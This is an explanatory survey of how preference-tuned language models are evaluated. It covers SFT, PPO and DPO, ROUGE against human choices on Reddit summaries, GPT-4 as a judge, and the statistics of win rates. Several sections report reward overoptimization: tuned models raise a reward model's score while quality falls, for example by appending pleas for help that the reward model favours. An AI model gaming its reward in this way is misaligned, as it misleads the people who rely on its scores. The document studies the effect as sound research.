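# Automatic Metrics and Judge-Based Comparisons in the Evaluation of Preference-Tuned Language Models

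## The methods being compared and the ways of scoring them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and generates text by sampling one token at a time. Training on large amounts of web text makes it fluent and knowledgeable, but it still only continues documents, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers or, in preference tuning, on judgments of which of two answers is better.

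Researchers have proposed many tuning methods, usually claiming that a new method gives better answers than an older one. Most of these claims rest on two kinds of evidence, automatic metrics and win rates. Automatic metrics are scores from a fixed program or a trained classifier. Win rates come from a second language model, the judge, which reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Both cost far less than paying people to read the answers, but they sometimes rank the methods differently.

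### Three ways to tune a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training by imitation. Take the prompt "Explain in at most 50 words why the sky is blue". A person writes a good answer, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. Let $x$ stand for the prompt, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the example answer, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training minimizes a sum of log-probabilities, which *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on a training library, gives in essentially this form:

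$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Human judgment affects SFT only through what people choose to write. The data contain no bad answers, so they don't show which of two fluent answers is worse. The other two methods usually start from the SFT model and penalize the model being trained for diverging from a frozen copy of it, called the reference model.

The second method is reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). It needs a number to push upward, and a reward model supplies one: a model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score $r(x,y)$. Its training data are comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each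 prompt and broke every ranking into pairs. To turn such choices into scores, researchers generally assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Only the difference counts, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The model also puts all answers to a prompt on one line, which rules out a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ for the rejected one, training the reward model means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which makes the labelers' actual choices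 as probable as possible.

PPO then tunes the language model toward high scores. The objective is the expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence (a measure of how far the tuned model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. In one step, the model writes an answer to the sky prompt and the reward model scores it at, say, 1.5. If the tuned model gives that answer $e^{10}$ times the probability that the reference model gives it, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the penalty is 0.5 and the net reward is 1.0. PPO adjusts the parameters to make answers with a high net reward more likely, and the cycle repeats with new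 answers. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. The PPO prompts had no human labels, so only the reward model judged the answers during that last stage.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that PPO's objective has an exact solution. The best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

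$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Divide an answer's probability under the model in training by its probability under the reference model, take the logarithm, and call the result the log-ratio $h_\theta(x,y)$. The loss is then

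$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\{h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\}\big)\Big]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the preference pairs, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are again the preferred and rejected answers, and $\beta$ again controls how far the model may move from the reference model. At the start, the trained and reference models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the log-ratio rises to 4 for the preferred answer and falls to −6 for the rejected one, the difference is 10. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this difference is scaled to 1, and the loss drops to $-\log \sigma(1)$, or 0.31. Log-ratios of −2 and −12 would give the same loss, so DPO can reduce its loss while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the log-ratio of the rejected answer falls further.

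PPO and DPO can start from the same preference judgments and still learn from different answers. PPO is an online method because it trains on answers the current model has just written, while basic DPO is offline and trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three sources of preference labels: human annotators, other language models, and votes on public posts such as Reddit comments.

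### Three instruments

Suppose the tuned model answers the sky prompt in 71 words, clearly and with a helpful remark about sunsets. A baseline model gives a correct, dry answer in 44 words. (Both answers and their scores are invented for illustration.)

A rule-based metric is a fixed program that always gives the same result for the same text. For example, if a prompt sets a limit of 50 words, the program might count the words in each response and give the baseline 1 for staying within the limit and the tuned model 0 for exceeding it. Unit tests for code and measures of overlap with a human-written answer are also rule-based metrics.

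A classifier metric is the output, within a fixed range, of a trained model such as a sentiment classifier or a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues measured the toxicity of answers with Perspective API, an automatic classifier, and also had people rate it. For the sky prompt, a reward model might score the tuned answer at 1.2 and the baseline at 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that 0.8 lead predicts that labelers would choose the tuned answer 69% of the time.

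The judge receives the prompt, both answers and an instruction to name the better one or declare a tie. Suppose it declares a tie when the tuned model's answer comes first and picks that answer when it comes second. If a tie counts as half a win, the tuned model averages 0.75 for this prompt. The tuned model therefore does better on two of the measures and the baseline does better on word count, although all three measures are working correctly. Which answer is better depends on how much the user cared about the limit.

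### The win rate and its sampling error

Evaluators run both orders because judges often lean toward one position. *NorEval* (2025), a benchmark for Norwegian language models, recorded its judge choosing the first answer 416 times and the second 538 times on a rewriting task. Its win-rate formula cancels a constant lean of this sort. Let $s_i(A,B)$ be the score on prompt $i$ when model A's answer comes first: 1 if the judge prefers A, 0 if it prefers B, and ½ for a tie. Let $s_i(B,A)$ be the score of model B when B's answer comes first. Over $n$ prompts, the win rate of A against B is

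$$W(A,B) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[s_i(A,B) + 1 - s_i(B,A)\Big]$$

A win rate is an average over a sample of prompts, so a different sample would probably give a different figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for scores of 0 or 1. With a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For a win rate of 55% on 805 prompts, the size of the AlpacaEval benchmark, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 / 805}$, or about 1.75 percentage points, and the interval runs from roughly 52% to 58%. The tuned model is probably ahead of the baseline, but the margin could be very small.

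Ties reduce the standard error slightly. Miller notes that the formula for 0-or-1 scores overstates the standard error when scores can fall in between, and if a fifth of the 805 verdicts were ties, the true value would be nearer 1.6 points. Judging each pair of answers in both orders yields 1,610 verdicts, but the sample is still 805 prompts because the two verdicts on each pair are not independent.

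Most disputes between methods concern the difference between two win rates, which is noisier than a single win rate. Suppose a second method scores 52% against the same baseline. If the two results were independent, the three-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.5 points and an interval from −2 to 8. Miller recommends subtracting the scores prompt by prompt, since prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points, and the interval barely includes zero. Only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures.

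### Absolute and comparative scores

Rules and classifiers usually score each answer on its own, while a win rate is meaningful only relative to a baseline. If the baseline is very weak, two good methods will both win nearly 100% of the time, and the difference between them disappears. Ouyang and colleagues, who used human judges, chose an SFT model that performed near the middle of the group as their baseline and also collected absolute ratings from 1 to 7.

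Comparing every pair of models would avoid depending on one baseline, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges' preferences can be cyclic (A over B, B over C, but C over A), so that a ranking based on a single baseline changes with the choice of baseline. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce such a cycle.

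A judge can also give each answer an absolute score, and the evidence is mixed on whether this works better than direct comparison. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt received identical absolute scores. When asked to compare two answers directly, the judge almost always preferred one, and these preferences recovered some of the information lost in the coarse scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) suggests that some such preferences are unreliable. One of its judges, GPT-4o-mini, gave two sets of answers average scores only 0.19 points apart on a ten-point scale, a difference well within chance, yet still picked winners when asked to compare them. On many questions where the scores were nearly equal, the winner changed when the comparison was repeated.

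Comparisons also seem easier to manipulate. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added distractor features, which judges favor but which don't improve quality, to the worse answers. Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases under comparison and in 9% under absolute scoring. A win rate is therefore more sensitive to small differences, including ones that should not count. It also doesn't show how large the differences are. A 60% win rate could mean a slight edge on most prompts or a large one on a few.

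### Reliability and validity

The sampling error of a win rate concerns reliability, which is whether repeating the measurement would give the same result. Validity is whether the score measures the quality people take it to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows this distinction from the social sciences and ties reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. Using more prompts averages out the noise from choosing prompts, but it doesn't reduce a bias that is the same on every prompt.

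Even as a measure of reliability, the standard error of 1.75 points is a minimum, because it leaves out variation from the choice of judge and the wording of the judge's instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated these components in applications to safety and political ideology, and found the usual standard errors 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. The corrected errors are therefore two to three times as large, and testing more prompts does not shrink the part that comes from the judge. If the same factor held for win rates, which is a guess, a 55% win rate on 805 prompts could not rule out a tie. The correction matters when the result is meant to hold under other judges, but a claim about one named judge with one fixed instruction does not need it.

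Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, show that a model can judge consistently and still miss most of what it is meant to detect. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. When the edits changed only the style, the verdicts stayed the same 94.5% of the time. Other edits were small but changed the correct verdict, as when a method that "may improve performance in this basin" became one that improves performance in all basins. Human annotators had determined which way these edits should move the verdict, and it moved that way only 31.9% of the time. Judging overclaiming is a different task from choosing between two chat answers, so the gap may not be the same size there.

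Validity also depends on what the score is for. On NorEval's rewriting task, a metric of character overlap with a human answer scored a Norwegian model, NorMistral-7B, well above Meta's Llama 3 8B, by 41.2 to 29.9. A judge told to disregard the language of the answer reversed the order, with average win rates of 58% for NorMistral and 80% for Llama. Llama had written two thirds of its answers in English, which is a serious fault for someone who wants Norwegian text but may not matter when testing whether a model can follow an instruction.

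Two recurring threats to validity in comparisons of tuning methods are that the score misses part of an answer's quality and that it rewards something irrelevant. A word count doesn't measure whether the explanation of the sky is correct, and a judge that overlooks a changed claim has the same defect, though it is harder to notice. If a judge favours long answers, any method that lengthens answers will win more comparisons, whether or not the answers improve.

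The third threat is that the score was the training target. PPO raises the reward model's score by design, so a high score from that same reward model is weak evidence of better answers, because the score can keep rising while quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. Milder versions are easy to overlook. Ouyang and colleagues used their reward model's score to choose which SFT model to keep, before any reinforcement learning. The choice probably did no harm, since their human ratings had improved along with the score, but they needed those ratings to check. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but when a language model has labelled its training pairs, a win rate from that same model partly measures how well DPO has learned the judge's preferences.

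## ROUGE against human choices on Reddit summaries

Summarization was an early test of whether automatic metrics can track the effects of preference tuning. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts, with SFT and then PPO, and paid people to compare the summaries. They also measured how often ROUGE, a standard summarization metric, agreed with those people. The models are small by today's standards, but people rather than another language model judged the summaries.

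### How ROUGE scores a summary

ROUGE measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L takes the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the common F1 version, which penalizes both missing and surplus words, the score for $m$ matches is

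$$\text{ROUGE} = \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

where $c$ and $r$ are the numbers of words (or word pairs) in the candidate summary and in the reference.

Suppose the reference is "My landlord has not repaired my fridge since last month." One model writes "Four weeks on, my fridge is still broken because the landlord won't fix it." This is a good paraphrase, but only "my", "fridge" and "landlord" match, so its ROUGE-1 score is 6/24, or 0.25. Another model writes "My landlord has repaired my fridge since last month." This says the opposite of the reference, but all nine of its words match, so it scores 18/19, or 0.95. ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, has the same problem, with scores of 0.09 and 0.82.

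### What people preferred

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). To limit the effect of length, they kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the 123,169 posts they kept were on relationships. They trained the SFT models on these summaries. Labelers then made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The researchers trained reward models on these comparisons and used PPO to tune SFT models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters against the reward models.

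Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what they understood from each one without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. On a subset of comparisons, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so no metric could be expected to match human choices much more often than that.

Labelers preferred the 1.3B PPO model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Some of the advantage came from length, because the PPO models had learned to write summaries near the upper length limit. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labeler's choice from the identities of the two models and the log of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. They then set the log ratio to zero to estimate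 the preference at equal length. This adjustment lowered the preference for the PPO models by about 5 points, but the estimated preference for the 6.7B PPO model over the references was still about 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7B PPO and SFT models.

The result does not show that comparisons are a better use of human labor than written examples. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, but the researchers could not afford to have them spend as long writing high-quality summaries for SFT.

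### Where ROUGE stopped agreeing

People preferred the PPO models' summaries to the SFT models', but the PPO models scored slightly lower on ROUGE. This was when the models always chose the most probable next token, as they did in the human evaluation. Someone with only the ROUGE scores would have concluded that PPO had no benefit or was slightly harmful. On news articles, however, the PPO models did better than the SFT models trained on Reddit by both ROUGE and human judgment.

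Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE on individual summaries. They took pairs of summaries written by the same model and counted how often the labeler chose the summary with the higher ROUGE score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Agreement with a labeler | 1.3B SFT pairs | 6.7B SFT pairs | 6.7B PPO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Picking the longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
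| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |

ROUGE weakly predicted which summaries people chose in the SFT pairs and did not predict their choices in the PPO pairs, where picking the longer summary worked better. The 6.7B reward model still agreed with 62% of human choices on the PPO pairs, even though PPO had tuned the summarization model against it. The smaller reward model's agreement fell to 57%.

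ROUGE's agreement with human choices fell partly because the PPO pairs were harder to judge, even for people, who agreed with each other only about 60% of the time (with a standard error of 6 points). Between the 6.7B SFT and PPO pairs, agreement fell by about 7 points for both ROUGE and the larger reward model. ROUGE had started only 7 points above chance, so this drop left it at about chance.

A metric can lose its value exactly where tuning succeeds, because successful tuning removes the differences that the metric detects. Suppose ROUGE always picks the better summary when only one of the two mentions the main problem in the post, and otherwise does no better than a coin flip. If a share $p$ of a model's summaries mention the problem, two random summaries differ in this respect with probability $2p(1-p)$, and ROUGE agrees with a reader who wants the problem mentioned at a rate of

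$$\tfrac{1}{2} + p(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 92%, agreement is 57%. If tuning raises $p$ to 99%, agreement drops to 51%, although ROUGE works as before. These shares are invented, but the labelers' ratings fit the explanation because PPO improved every quality they rated, especially coverage of the important information.

A second problem is that ROUGE treats the human-written reference summary as the ideal, even though labelers preferred the PPO summaries to it more often than not. Once a model writes better summaries than the reference, making them more like the reference can make them worse.

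ROUGE can still be informative for other sets of summaries. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) compares ROUGE and reward models with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). ROUGE-1 reached 0.41 for relevance and 0.53 for factual consistency with the article. A reward model trained on 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons from the Reddit data reached 0.60 and 0.69. But one trained on 2,000 comparisons with the most disagreement among labelers did worse than ROUGE-1 on all four qualities the experts rated. The advantage of a learned metric over ROUGE therefore depends on the quality of its labels.

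### Optimizing each score until it fails

A more demanding test is to optimize a metric and ask people whether they like the result. Best-of-N sampling optimizes a metric without further training. The SFT model writes N summaries of a post, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues tested values of N up to 2,048. With ROUGE as the metric, human preference for the selected summaries peaked at a smaller N, and at a much lower level, than with any of the three reward models they tried.

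The reward models also had limits, which appeared in a separate test when the researchers ran PPO against an earlier 1.3B reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse while their scores kept rising, until the scores were negatively correlated with human preference. For a post about a landlord and a broken fridge, one heavily optimized model produced a summary beginning "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" That model had reached a KL divergence of 250 from the SFT model, compared with 14 and 18 for the final PPO models.

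Nearly all the published samples from the heavily optimized model end in a plea for help, which may have exploited a weakness in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues took reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose writers aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3B reward model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time, compared with a quarter of the time for the 6.7B model. Both models also tended to score longer text higher.

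### How overoptimization scales

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall systematically. Human labels for so many measurements would have been too expensive, so a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized language models against the proxies, and watched the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

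$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors overtake it (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty). Under the best-of-N formula, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the gain is gone at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. PPO degrades more slowly. Its score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions then held up to N = 60,000.

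Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the attainable gold score, but proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It acted much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Random error explains only part of the failure. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so only half of the apparent gain is real. But in this model the gold score would never fall under any amount of optimization. The observed decline requires another kind of error, such as high scores for text unlike the reward model's training data.

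Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the benefit of preference data grows with its quantity. They used a 70B gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only 40%. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence worth allowing grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. The experiments covered best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, but they did not include PPO training or human labels, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

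DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on the same Reddit data with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same pairs. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased, and Gao's PPO formula fitted them well. Runs with weak KL constraints often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less affected, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

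Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to an underconstrained loss. Both answers in a pair can become less likely during training, and the lost probability then goes to answers outside the data, which the labels don't cover. How often a DPO model ranked preference pairs correctly was almost unrelated to its win rate, so the usual training statistics gave little warning. Because a judge supplied the win rates, these results are weaker evidence about human preference than the original PPO test, though the curve has the same shape.

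Researchers are still studying remedies for over-optimization. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes training several small DPO-style models on separate parts of the data and using them as an ensemble. Its guarantee applies to a simplified setting with a finite table of prompts and answers.

### Overlap metrics in 2025 and 2026

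Researchers evaluating tuned models have become less interested in overlap with references. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate generated text, describes a shift toward metrics that need no reference, especially language-model judges, and criticizes many researchers for using these judges without checking that they work for the task. Overlap metrics are still in use, for example in NorEval's rewriting task.

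There is also a serious case for reviving these metrics. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures what share of an answer's word sequences also occur in a reference and penalizes answers that are too short. On 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, BLEU with five references written by language models agreed with the votes 74.2% of the time. A strong 8B reward model reached 76.7%, and picking the longer answer reached 65.1%. ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU.

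These figures are compatible with the 50% that Stiennon and colleagues found for ROUGE. In the Reddit test, ROUGE scored summaries from a single tuned model against references that people often liked less than the summaries. Arena pairs can differ much more in quality, and the best references came from models that probably wrote better answers than either candidate. When Chang and colleagues took their single reference from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, BLEU's agreement dropped to 60.9%, below the figure for length alone.

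BLEU even worked as a training reward in place of a reward model. A 7B model trained this way averaged 44.6 on four instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 45.9 with the 8B reward model and 40.0 with SFT. On a Llama model, however, SFT scored higher than both. Chang and colleagues drew most of their training prompts from writing tasks, where BLEU had agreed well with people's judgments. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, probably because two equivalent expressions can have few symbols in common.

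## The first DPO experiments, scored by a sentiment classifier and by GPT-4

In the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues tested it on three tasks: continuing film reviews, summarizing Reddit posts and answering chat questions. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews. For the summaries, they used posts from an existing Reddit dataset and trained on human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. ROUGE had tracked people's choices poorly, so they used GPT-4 instead of paid labelers to pick the better summary. They then asked volunteers to repeat some of GPT-4's comparisons. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but many later papers evaluate new methods similarly.

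### Film reviews and the reward–KL frontier

In the film-review task, the model receives the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb review and must continue it in a positive tone. Rafailov and colleagues trained an SFT model on real reviews and sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. A published sentiment classifier estimated the probability that each continuation was positive. In each of the six possible pairs per opening, the continuation with the higher probability counted as preferred. The same classifier later scored the tuned models, so its output was the true reward by definition.

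A model can usually gain reward by moving further from the reference model, so reward alone does not show which method is better. Rafailov and colleagues therefore plotted average reward against KL divergence from the reference model. They did 22 training runs, including DPO with four values of $\beta$ and PPO with four target KL divergences, and measured each model every 100 training steps. A method's reward–KL frontier is the highest reward it reached at each KL divergence.

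A simplified case shows what the frontier measures. Suppose every review is either positive, with a reward of 1, or negative, with a reward of 0, and the reference model writes a share $q$ of positive ones. The smallest KL divergence at which a tuned model can write a share $p$ of positive reviews is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If $q$ is 50%, raising the share to 90% requires a KL divergence of 0.37, and raising it to 100% requires 0.69. A model that reaches 100% at a KL divergence of 10 has changed much more than its tone. It might, for example, always write one sentence of praise that the reference model writes once in 22,000 reviews. This loss of variety would show up in the KL divergence but not in the average reward.

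DPO reached the highest reward at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's actual scores instead of a reward model's estimates. PPO's objective has an exact solution, which gives the highest possible reward at its KL divergence. DPO's lead therefore means that the PPO runs did not find that solution, and better settings might have closed the gap. Rafailov and colleagues did try to give PPO a fair chance by normalizing the rewards and tuning its settings further.

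The comparison is a fair test of optimization. DPO and PPO optimize the same objective, the labels contain no human error, and comparing the methods across the full range of KL divergences avoids choosing a penalty that favors one of them. Scoring a model with its own training target is usually a flaw, but it is appropriate here because the experiment tests how well each method optimizes a known target.

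The frontier is much weaker evidence about open-ended quality. The classifier doesn't measure whether an argument is coherent or an account of the plot is accurate, and a model could raise its reward by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues had found the default classifier somewhat inaccurate and switched to a larger one, so such mistakes were a real concern. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the frontier a heuristic and say it is unclear how well rewards describe successful tuning.

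The task nevertheless became a standard test. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose about 100 new loss functions and kept those that did best on MT-Bench, a benchmark graded by GPT-4. They then used film reviews, Reddit summaries and AlpacaEval as held-out tests. The loss with the highest MT-Bench score did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, which illustrates why a method needs testing on tasks that weren't used to select it.

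### Summaries and chat answers judged by GPT-4

There was no true reward for the Reddit summaries, so Rafailov and colleagues used win rates against the human-written references. They gave GPT-4 the post and the two summaries in random order, and it wrote a one-sentence comparison before choosing a summary. DPO and PPO started from the same 6B SFT model.

DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0. (Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most probable one, and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities.) At high temperatures PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untuned base model, while DPO's changed much less. Further SFT on only the preferred summaries did not significantly improve performance.

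A four-point lead is small for this kind of measurement. If the two win rates were independent, the lead would exceed the 95% margin of error only with about 1,200 or more prompts. DPO's stability across temperatures is a separate advantage, though it matters less to someone who can run PPO at temperature 0.

DPO's lead over PPO was larger on news articles, which were not in either model's preference-tuning data. Against the reference summaries, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO won 26% at temperature 0, and they won 31% and 23% at temperature 0.25. Both models lost to the references most of the time, so the result shows only that DPO performed better than PPO after the change of subject. Rafailov and colleagues call it initial evidence that DPO can generalize as well as PPO, even though PPO was also trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts.

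The chat task gives almost no direct evidence about how DPO compares with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but could not find a prompt or temperature that made it beat even the untuned 2.8B base model on which their DPO model was built. They used best-of-128 sampling with a reward model as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better, and was the only computationally efficient method to beat the answers that people had preferred in the dataset.

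The DPO paper's published examples include an error by GPT-4 as judge. Asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model correctly answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred the dataset's answer, "11", and called it accurate. One example does not establish an error rate, and nobody measured one for the chat results, because the human check covered only the Reddit summaries.

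### The human check

The 25 volunteers were Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, most of them in computer science. Each judged 25 pairs of summaries, and Rafailov and colleagues excluded one volunteer who finished late. Every pair compared a summary from PPO at temperature 0 with one from DPO at 0.25, SFT at 0.25 or PPO at 1, which were chosen to cover a wide range of quality. Most of the DPO pairs and all of the pairs with PPO at temperature 1 had two judges each, while the SFT pairs had one.

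Rafailov and colleagues used two prompts to have GPT-4 compare summaries. In the simple prompt, they asked which summary better covered the most important points, the same question the volunteers answered. In the concise prompt, they added that a good summary leaves out irrelevant details, because GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when given the simple prompt.

| Against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
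|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, humans | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement with a human, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement with a human, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between two humans | 65% | not measured | 87% |

All three sets of win rates rank the opponents in the same order. But whether DPO beat PPO, the most important result for the paper, depended on the prompt. GPT-4 leaned toward PPO with the simple prompt and toward DPO with the concise one. With about 150 pairs, the standard error of either figure is about 4 points, so neither is clearly different from a tie. The human figure is slightly more precise, with a standard error of about 3.3 points and a 95% interval from 51% to 65%, after allowing for the correlation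 between two judgments of the same pair.

The SFT result comes from only 122 judgments. Its standard error is 4.5 points, and the interval runs from 34% to 52%, so the volunteers did not clearly prefer PPO to SFT. GPT-4 clearly preferred PPO with either prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable proxy for people because it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. Part of that agreement comes from one-sided comparisons. Two people who each reject high-temperature PPO 83% of the time would agree on 72% of pairs even if they chose independently. The DPO pairs are a harder test, and on them GPT-4 agreed with a volunteer slightly more often than two volunteers agreed with each other.

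High agreement on individual pairs can still go with a wrong win rate. Let $b$ be the share of judgments in which the person picks the tested method and GPT-4 picks the baseline, and let $c$ be the share in which the reverse happens. Then

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - b - c, \qquad W_{\text{judge}} = W_{\text{human}} - b + c$$

The agreement rate reflects how many disagreements there are, but not whether they favor one side, which is what determines the error in the win rate. Two people drawn from the same pool disagree equally often in each direction on average, so their disagreements cancel out in the win rate. A judge may disagree with people more often in one direction, which would skew its win rate.

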